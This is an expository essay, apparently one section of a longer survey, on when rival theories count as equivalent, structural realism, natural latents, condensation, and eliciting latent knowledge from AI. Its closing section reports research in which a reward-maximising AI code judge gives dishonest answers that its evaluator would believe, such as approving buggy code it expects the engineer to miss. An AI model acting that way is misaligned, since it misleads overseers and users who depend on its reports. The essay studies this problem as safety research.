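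Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two standard formulations of classical physics, are less clear-cut. Lagrangian mechanics describes a system by its positions and velocities, and Hamiltonian mechanics by its positions and momenta. If a 2 kg ball moves at 3 m/s, its momentum is 6 kg m/s, and dividing by the mass gives back the velocity. For ordinary systems one can always translate in this way, and the predictions are the same. (The translation is not one-to-one for some systems, whose momenta don't determine their velocities.)

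Philosophers still disagree about whether the two formulations have the same structure. In Lagrangian mechanics, velocity is by definition the rate at which position changes, so the two can't trade places. Hamiltonian mechanics permits changes of variables that mix position and momentum. For a ball on a spring, in suitable units, the equations are

$$\dot x = p, \qquad \dot p = -x,$$

where $x$ is the position, $p$ the momentum, and a dot marks a rate of change. If we rename $p$ as "position" and $-x$ as "momentum", the equations keep exactly the same form. If only what survives such renaming is real, Hamiltonian mechanics doesn't distinguish position from momentum, and it has less structure than Lagrangian mechanics. If a Hamiltonian model also records which variables are positions, this difference disappears. The equations don't settle which view is right.

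Some of the best-known rival theories in quantum mechanics make different predictions. In the textbook theory, a wave function gives the probabilities of measurement results and suddenly changes, or "collapses", when somebody makes a measurement. David Bohm's 1952 theory has no collapse and gives each particle a definite position, which the wave function guides. The many-worlds theory also has no collapse but adds no positions, so every possible result occurs in some branch of the wave function. Spontaneous-collapse theories change the equation for the wave function so that it collapses at random by itself, rarely for a single particle but very quickly for a large object.

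| Theories compared | Same predictions? |
|---|---|
| Bohm's theory and many-worlds | Yes, provided Bohm's particles start with the usual probabilities and many-worlds can account for those probabilities, which is disputed |
| Either of these and the textbook theory | Almost: the part of the wave that didn't collapse could have extremely unlikely effects |
| Either of these and spontaneous collapse | No: large enough objects should stop behaving like waves |

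Bohm compared the chance of seeing an effect of the uncollapsed wave to the chance of a kettle freezing on a fire. Norton replies that one could once have used the same comparison to dismiss the observable differences between two theories of heat, and physicists did find such differences when they looked at things other than kettles. He also points out that a traditionalist can regard the particle positions in Bohm's theory as superfluous, because the wave function is enough to predict the results. Norton doesn't take sides.

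### Standards for calling two theories the same

Several of these disputes turn on what it takes for two theories to be the same. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks the main criteria. In this literature a *model* of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true, roughly one way the world could be if the theory holds. From strictest to loosest, the criteria are:

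- *Logical equivalence*: the theories have exactly the same models, which requires them to use the same vocabulary.
- *Definitional equivalence*: each theory can define the other's terms, and the definitions fit together.
- *Morita equivalence*: as above, except that the definitions may also introduce new kinds of object.
- *Categorical equivalence*: the models of one theory match those of the other, and so do the maps between models.
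- *Empirical equivalence*: the theories have the same observable consequences.

Logical equivalence is too strict for most purposes. Describing an ordering with "less than" gives a logically different theory from describing it with "less than or equal to". But x ≤ y means that x < y or x = y, and x < y means that x ≤ y and x ≠ y, so the two theories are definitionally equivalent. Quine's example swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. The new theory would contradict the old one word for word, but nobody would think that physics had changed. Clark Glymour brought definitional equivalence into the philosophy of science to make this kind of translation between theories precise.

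Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, give a simple pair of theories that are not definitionally equivalent. One has a single kind of object, and each object has exactly one of two properties. The other has two kinds of object. Similarly, a school could keep one register that marks each person as a pupil or a teacher, or it could keep separate registers of pupils and teachers. Both systems record the same information, but a definition in Glymour's sense can only introduce new terms for the objects already there, and the two theories have different kinds of object.

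Morita equivalence allows four ways of making a new kind: selecting the objects with some property, pooling two kinds, forming ordered pairs, and treating objects as one when they stand in a suitable relation. The theories are Morita equivalent because splitting the single register by its marks gives the two separate ones, and pooling those, with a mark for where each name came from, gives back the single one.

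The same methods can show that plane geometry with only points is equivalent to geometry with both points and lines. A line is defined as a pair of distinct points, and two pairs count as the same line when all their points are collinear.

### Gravity as a force or as curvature

Physicists rarely write their theories as axioms in formal logic, so definitional equivalence is hard to apply to them. Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, instead compares theories by their categories of models. His main example is the two theories in the title, which are not equivalent under a strict criterion but can be under a looser one.

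In Newton's theory, spacetime is flat and gravity is a force. In modern form, a gravitational potential $\varphi$ depends on the density of matter $\rho$ by

$$\nabla^2 \varphi = 4\pi\rho,$$

in units that set the gravitational constant to one, and every body accelerates by $-\nabla\varphi$. In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed a version without the force, in which matter curves spacetime and a falling body follows the straightest available path. The two theories predict the same motions for any given distribution of matter.

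Each model of Newton's theory corresponds to exactly one curved model, but one curved model can correspond to several Newtonian models. Suppose Ada thinks that a distant star drifts without accelerating, while Ben thinks that a uniform gravitational field pulls everything in the universe in one direction at 10 m/s². They disagree about which bodies are accelerating, but because everything falls together, the distances between bodies are the same in both accounts. In the curved theory, the star follows a straightest path, and one model covers both accounts. Glymour's criterion requires a unique model in each direction, so it counts the theories as different.

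Electromagnetism raises the same difficulty. Physicists can describe it by the field or by a potential from which they calculate the field, and infinitely many potentials give the same field. Glymour's criterion also counts these descriptions as different theories, although physicists normally regard them as one. Weatherall therefore requires only that translating from one description to the other and back gives the same model, up to differences that have no physical meaning in the theory. His criterion is an equivalence of categories that preserves observable content, where each category consists of a theory's models and maps showing which models count as the same.

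Whether the two theories of gravity are equivalent depends on how we understand Newton's. They are equivalent if Ada and Ben differ only by convention, but not if they describe different situations. Weatherall leans towards the first reading, partly because the second leads to contradictions in a universe filled evenly with matter. If matter occupies only a limited region and the gravitational field vanishes far away, a uniform field like Ben's is impossible, and the theories are equivalent on either reading.

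He concludes that a flat and a curved description of spacetime can sometimes represent the same facts. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) emphasises that this conclusion depends on which models we first choose to treat as equivalent, as well as on the mathematics. Identifiability similarly depends on which parameter settings we count as the same.

Categorical equivalence can also be too loose, as Barrett and Halvorson argue. In their example, one theory describes a single object and an infinite list of independent properties that it may have or lack. A second theory adds that if the object has the first property, it has all the others. Both theories have as many models as there are infinite sequences of heads and tails, and no map connects models with different properties. We can therefore pair up the models in any way we like, so the categories are equivalent even though the second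 theory rules out possibilities that the first allows. Weatherall's requirement that matching models agree on what we observe would prevent this pairing if the properties were observable, but not if they were hidden.

All of these criteria except the last compare only the form of theories, so they can miss differences in what the theories are about. For example, the same equation governs a weight on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit, although these are different physical systems. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) makes the related point that some pairs of physical theories meet even the criterion of logical equivalence but disagree once we interpret them.

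### Does structure survive?

Structural realists think that we should believe what successful theories imply about the structure of the world, but not what they imply about the things that have this structure. Their standard example is light. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether, and he worked out how much of it a surface reflects. Light that strikes glass head-on, for instance, loses the fraction

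$$\left(\frac{1.5 - 1}{1.5 + 1}\right)^2 = 0.04,$$

or 4 per cent, where 1.5 is the factor by which light slows down in glass. Physicists later gave up the elastic ether in favour of electromagnetic fields, but they kept Fresnel's equations. Structural realists infer that he was right about the relations and wrong about what stood in them.

Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, argues that equivalent rivals pose no threat to structural realism, because structural realists regard them as "cognitively indistinguishable". He also argues that having the same observable consequences is a stronger requirement than people have recognised, and that theories that meet it must agree on many clearly theoretical claims.

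The mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for views of this kind in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell. Suppose all we know about ten hidden things is that some relation arranges them in a ring. We can put any ten coins in any order and define a relation that links each coin to the next and the last to the first. This relation is a list of pairs, so it exists wherever the coins are. Some such relation therefore exists for *any* ten things, and we have learned only how many hidden things there are.

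One reply is that only genuine relations, such as causal ones, count. This gives the claim some content, but it requires knowing which relations are genuine, which goes beyond knowing the structure. Another reply requires the hidden things to stand in the right relations to observable ones. This rules out most arbitrary relations, but not enough of them. If a theory's observable consequences are true and there are enough hidden things, we can usually define relations that make the rest of the theory true. The structural realist would then believe little more than van Fraassen does.

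Some structural realists answer that structure includes what would happen if things were different. If we move one of the coins, nothing happens to its neighbours in the list, whereas switching on a lamp that controls another lamp changes both. This makes the claim about structure much stronger than a claim about passive observations, but we can test it only where we can intervene. Even interventions don't fully settle it, since Ada and Ben still disagree about the lamps.

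Wentworth and Lorell connect Quine's version of the problem with AI, since a person and an AI system might make the same testable predictions using radically different internal concepts. One piece of their evidence that this doesn't usually happen is that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A few examples would hardly narrow down a word's meaning if a baby considered every possible grouping of things equally likely. People therefore seem to start with similar ideas about which groupings matter, although this doesn't show that the world itself divides up in the same way.

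## Translating concepts between learners that agree on forecasts

People may start out with similar ideas about which groupings matter, but an AI system or a future scientist may not share them. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a learner can be sure that her concepts will translate into another learner's, whatever those are.

Ada and Ben give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each uses a latent variable to explain how the observations are related. Both latents *mediate*, meaning that the two observations are independent given the latent's value. The latents may have nothing else in common. Ada wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Ben's latent could work out the value of hers.

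An example from *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) shows what such a latent might be. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Given the topic, the first word carries no information about the second. If Ada's latent is the topic, she has her guarantee, because Ben can't explain how the two words are connected without a latent that determines the topic.

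### Why the latent must show up twice

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Ada has the guarantee exactly when she can recover her latent from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. They call a latent *natural* if it mediates between the two observations and can be recovered from either one alone. The topic is natural, since a single word such as "saw" reveals it.

Suppose Ada can calculate her latent as $f_1(X_1)$ or as $f_2(X_2)$, always with the same result. Because Ben's latent mediates, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given its value, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. (If each were "animals" half the time and "tools" half the time, they would differ half the time.) So for each value of Ben's latent, Ada's has only one possible value, which makes hers a function of his.

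For the other direction, Ben can use $X_1$ as his latent. It mediates trivially, since someone who knows $X_1$ can't learn any more about it from $X_2$. Ben could equally use $X_2$, so if Ada's latent has to be a function of whatever Ben uses, it has to be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$. These choices of latent are the same odd explanations that treated one thermometer's reading as the hidden cause of both readings.

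If Ada's and Ben's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only by a relabelling. The theorem doesn't help anyone find these functions, which could be very hard to compute. Wentworth and Lorell add that two people who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### A coin and two medians

Few latents meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the information, in bits, that the two observations still share when we know Ben's latent, and let $\epsilon_2$ be the most uncertainty that remains about Ada's variable when we see only one of the observations. Then

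$$H(\text{Ada's variable} \mid \text{Ben's latent}) \le \epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2,$$

where $H$ is the average remaining uncertainty.

Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Its bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ben's latent is the bias, which mediates between the two batches exactly, so $\epsilon_1$ is 0. Ada's variable is the median of the first batch, which is in effect whichever side came up more often. The first batch settles it. The second batch nearly does, because both will have the same median unless the bias is very close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain on average. So the bias must determine Ada's median to within about 0.12 bits. (A direct calculation gives about 0.04.)

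The median isn't a natural latent because it doesn't mediate. Two batches with mostly heads will usually also have similar numbers of heads, and the median doesn't account for that similarity. The bias does mediate, but no finite number of tosses is enough to determine it exactly. If we round the bias to the nearest tenth, about a third of a bit of uncertainty about the rounded value remains after 1,000 tosses. Given the rounded value, the two batches still share roughly 0.9 bits, compared with 3.9 bits if we knew nothing about the bias. Finer rounding reduces the shared information but leaves more uncertainty about the rounded value. So even for a coin, the standard example of a hidden cause, the two conditions hold only approximately.

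### What the theorem takes for granted

Often no natural latent exists. An exact one requires a fact that each observation determines on its own, and the observations must be independent given that fact. The two lamps that match on 80 per cent of days have no such fact. All four combinations of on and off occur, so the state of lamp X never makes the state of lamp Y certain. The lamps also aren't independent, so no latent that explains their connection can be exactly natural.

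Natural latents are more plausible when many parts of a system carry the same information. Any sizeable portion of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the gas's temperature, and distant portions are almost independent given that temperature. Something similar holds over time when part of a system's state lasts and information about the rest is soon lost. The early and late states then share only the information in the part that lasts.

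The learners must also divide their observations in the same way. Suppose two lamps always match and a third is independent of them. Ada compares the first lamp with the other two, and her natural latent is the state of the matching pair. Ben compares the matching pair with the third lamp. These are independent, so he needs no latent and has none from which to calculate Ada's. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, notes that dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. The theorem therefore shows how learners who share some concepts can come to share more.

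Finally, the theorem assumes that Ada and Ben give exactly the same probabilities to the observations, but a lemma in Wentworth and Lorell's appendix lets us relax this. Suppose the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Ben's forecasts from Ada's is $\epsilon$ bits, and his latent mediates exactly under his own probabilities. If Ada keeps her own forecasts but uses Ben's rule for inferring his latent from the observations, then by the lemma the observations share at most $\epsilon$ bits of information given his latent. If Ada can recover her own latent exactly from either observation, it is part of the information they share, so at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about it remain given Ben's latent.

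A small divergence therefore provides some guarantee here, although for neural networks it didn't guarantee similar embeddings. But the guarantee is an average, so it is weak for rare events. Suppose two sensors sound an alarm together on one day in a million and are otherwise silent. Ada's latent is whether there is an alarm. Ben thinks that each sensor sounds an alarm on one day in a million, independently of the other, so he uses no latent. The divergence between their forecasts is only about 0.00002 bits, but Ben has no concept from which anyone could recover Ada's.

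### Filing information under several headings

In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed *condensation*, a theory that handles many observations and many latents at once, rather than a single latent between two observations. Demski explains it with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep what they know in notebooks and tag each notebook with one or more questions. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must then fetch every notebook with any of those tags. A good filing system minimizes the text the clerk has to fetch.

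Kirchner applies this to three words on one topic. Each word contains one bit about the topic and one bit that picks out the word within the topic. The clerk could file each word separately, file the topic under all three words, or file it by mistake under only the second and third. In the last case, the first word's notebook must contain the topic too. These are the numbers of bits the clerk has to fetch:

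| Question | Words filed separately | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 | Topic filed under all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The values in the last column are the best possible because they equal the information in the answers. Eisenstat defines a perfect condensation as a system of latents that achieves this for every question.

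His main theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same observations, such as Ada's and Ben's. For any set of observations, Ada's notebooks whose tags include the whole set collectively contain the same information as Ben's. The two learners may still distribute that information differently among their notebooks. An approximate version covers systems that come close to the minimum.

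But some observations have no good condensation. Demski attributes this to the way information can combine. One example is the source that emits two random bits and then a symbol showing whether they match. Each symbol carries 1 bit and any two carry 2 bits, but all three together carry only 2. A perfect condensation would need 1 bit in the notebook for each pair and −1 bit in the notebook for all three, which is impossible.

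Demski is also concerned that the theory counts only the effort of fetching information and ignores the effort of computing with it. The results depend on the assumptions that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Demski finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the results they give.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes how much remains open. It discusses a condition called *almost perfect condensation*, which requires, among other things, that one can reconstruct a latent from any large enough share of the observations it contributes to. If both learners' latents are also "well-separated", meaning roughly that no two contribute to nearly the same observations, each of Ada's latents should match one of Ben's. Without this separation, a small set of Ben's latents determines each of Ada's, but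 single latents may not match. Eisenstat gives these results informally, without proofs.

Eisenstat's example of the weaker kind of agreement is a random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at each moment with equal probability. Given the walker's position at the halfway point, the two halves of the walk are independent. So Ada can use that position as a latent, then the positions a quarter and three quarters of the way through, and so on. Ben can do the same but cut the walk at different moments, so none of his latents need to match hers. But if Ada has the position at step 500, and Ben has the positions at steps 490 and 510, his two usually determine hers to within two or three steps. Eisenstat asks whether this is the strongest agreement a theorem could establish here.

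Evidence from neural networks is preliminary. Kirchner extracted yes-or-no features from small language models, filed each under the words it correlated with, and scored the result. One method for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, looks for directions in a network's activity such that only a few are active at a time. On artificial data with seven known shared facts, it achieved 86 per cent of the best possible result. The older method of principal components, which finds the directions of greatest variation, did better in a test where GPT-2 had to recognise when one of 50 words was repeated. The autoencoder's best features each recognised a single word, whereas the principal components split the words into larger groups. Kirchner points out that none of this tests the agreement theorem. A test could, for example, train two autoencoders from different random starts and compare what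 they find.

### Asking an AI what it knows

*Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes both theories as attempts to show that learners who agree about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, also share abstract concepts. If learners can agree about the variables without sharing the concepts, this matters in practice when a person relies on an AI system to interpret instruments.

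Suppose a cold store has two thermometers, and its manager and an AI system forecast their readings equally well. The manager explains the readings by the temperature of the food. The AI might explain them by thousands of quantities, such as the movement of air in each corner and the state of the wiring, none of which is the food's temperature. If the manager asks whether the food is cold, answering her requires a map from the AI's quantities to hers. One map gives the temperature of the food and another gives what the thermometers show, and the two agree unless a thermometer fails.

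In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is to train an AI to report what it knows, however training shapes its internal workings. They called one part of the difficulty *ontology mismatch*. A learner's ontology is the set of things its model refers to, and an AI's ontology may differ from ours.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem could help with this, but only if we choose the right observations. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two readings, the manager can already learn any natural latent from either one, and it is the same whether the food is cold or somebody has jammed both thermometers. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are instead what we would find by opening boxes in two distant parts of the store, the temperature is approximately a natural latent. An AI whose model explains why the boxes are alike must then contain the temperature in some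 form. But this requires the manager and the AI to agree on their forecasts about the boxes, which they may not do even if they agree about the thermometers.

### Goals that refer to a discarded model

A mismatch can also arise within one agent over time. When an agent replaces its model with a better one, a goal defined in terms of the old model may no longer have a clear meaning. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. Suppose an agent believes in Newton's absolute space and wants to bring a rock to absolute rest. If it then adopts a theory without absolute space, no state of the rock counts as success. It could aim instead for rest relative to the Earth or to the distant stars, but its forecasts give it no reason to prefer either.

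The word in the goal may also stay the same while its meaning changes, which is easier to overlook. Take the two-state machine that Ada thinks is slow to leave state A and Ben thinks is slow to leave state B. An agent that uses Ada's model and aims to keep the machine in B would believe the machine is there a sixth of the time. If it switched to Ben's model, it would put the figure at five sixths. It would think it was doing five times as well, although its forecasts of the outputs hadn't changed.

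A goal about how often the machine outputs a 0 would survive the switch, since the two models agree about that. So would a goal about a natural latent, provided that the new model makes the same forecasts about the two observations and fully explains the connection between them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to build concepts that future theories will be able to express. But these goals cover only some of what people care about. For example, no observation can show whether a treated patient would have survived without the treatment.

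### The impossibility result

Even a learner with the right concepts may not report them honestly. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume there is no ontology mismatch, meaning that the developers and the AI use the same variables. Their causal diagrams also include the AI's decisions and reward.

They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the most probable value under the AI's own model. For instance, a football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time is honest when he repeats the linesman's call, even if that call is wrong.

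For some questions, the AI's observations always determine the answer in the true model of the environment. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that decides well enough after every intervention has a nearly correct model. Friedl and colleagues infer that beyond some level of competence, such an agent's best guess on these questions is always right, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Developers could then encourage honesty on these questions by rewarding true answers.

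The reward depends on what an evaluator believes, so it can favour dishonest answers. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that judges whether code is correct and an engineer who marks its answers. If the AI recognises a kind of bug that it can predict the engineer will miss, it gets more reward for saying that code with the bug is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes predictable mistakes like this in training, every agent that maximises the reward is dishonest and gives the answers the evaluator would believe. If the AI can't predict the mistakes, honesty may still earn the most reward.

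Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the engineer marks 10,000 pieces of code perfectly, but subtler bugs would fool them. "Say what is true" and "say what the engineer will believe" then lead to the same 10,000 answers and the same reward. An agent with a correct model of the world that always says what the engineer will believe therefore performs perfectly in training. So if a training method may produce any agent that performs perfectly, it may produce this one, which will say that code with the subtler bugs is correct.

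The two goals, like green and grue, agree on the observed cases but differ on others. The proof is short because it assumes that training is indifferent between all agents that earn the same reward. Real training methods aren't, and the theorem gives no probability that the dishonest agent will emerge. Perhaps training favours simpler rules, and reporting one's own belief is simpler than modelling what an engineer would notice. But modelling the engineer could be simpler, especially for a network that already predicts human judgements for other purposes. The abstract's claim that no method relying only on feedback about behaviour can provide certainty is broader than the theorem, because such a method might still favour one agent over another.

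The theorem also assumes that every question refers unambiguously to a variable that both sides have. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable with no counterpart in one's own model. Feedback based on the network's internal workings could distinguish the two agents where their answers can't, and the paper suggests giving such feedback. Developers would then have to know which of the network's internal quantities are its beliefs about the code and which are its predictions of the engineer, but the two have the same value in all 10,000 training cases.
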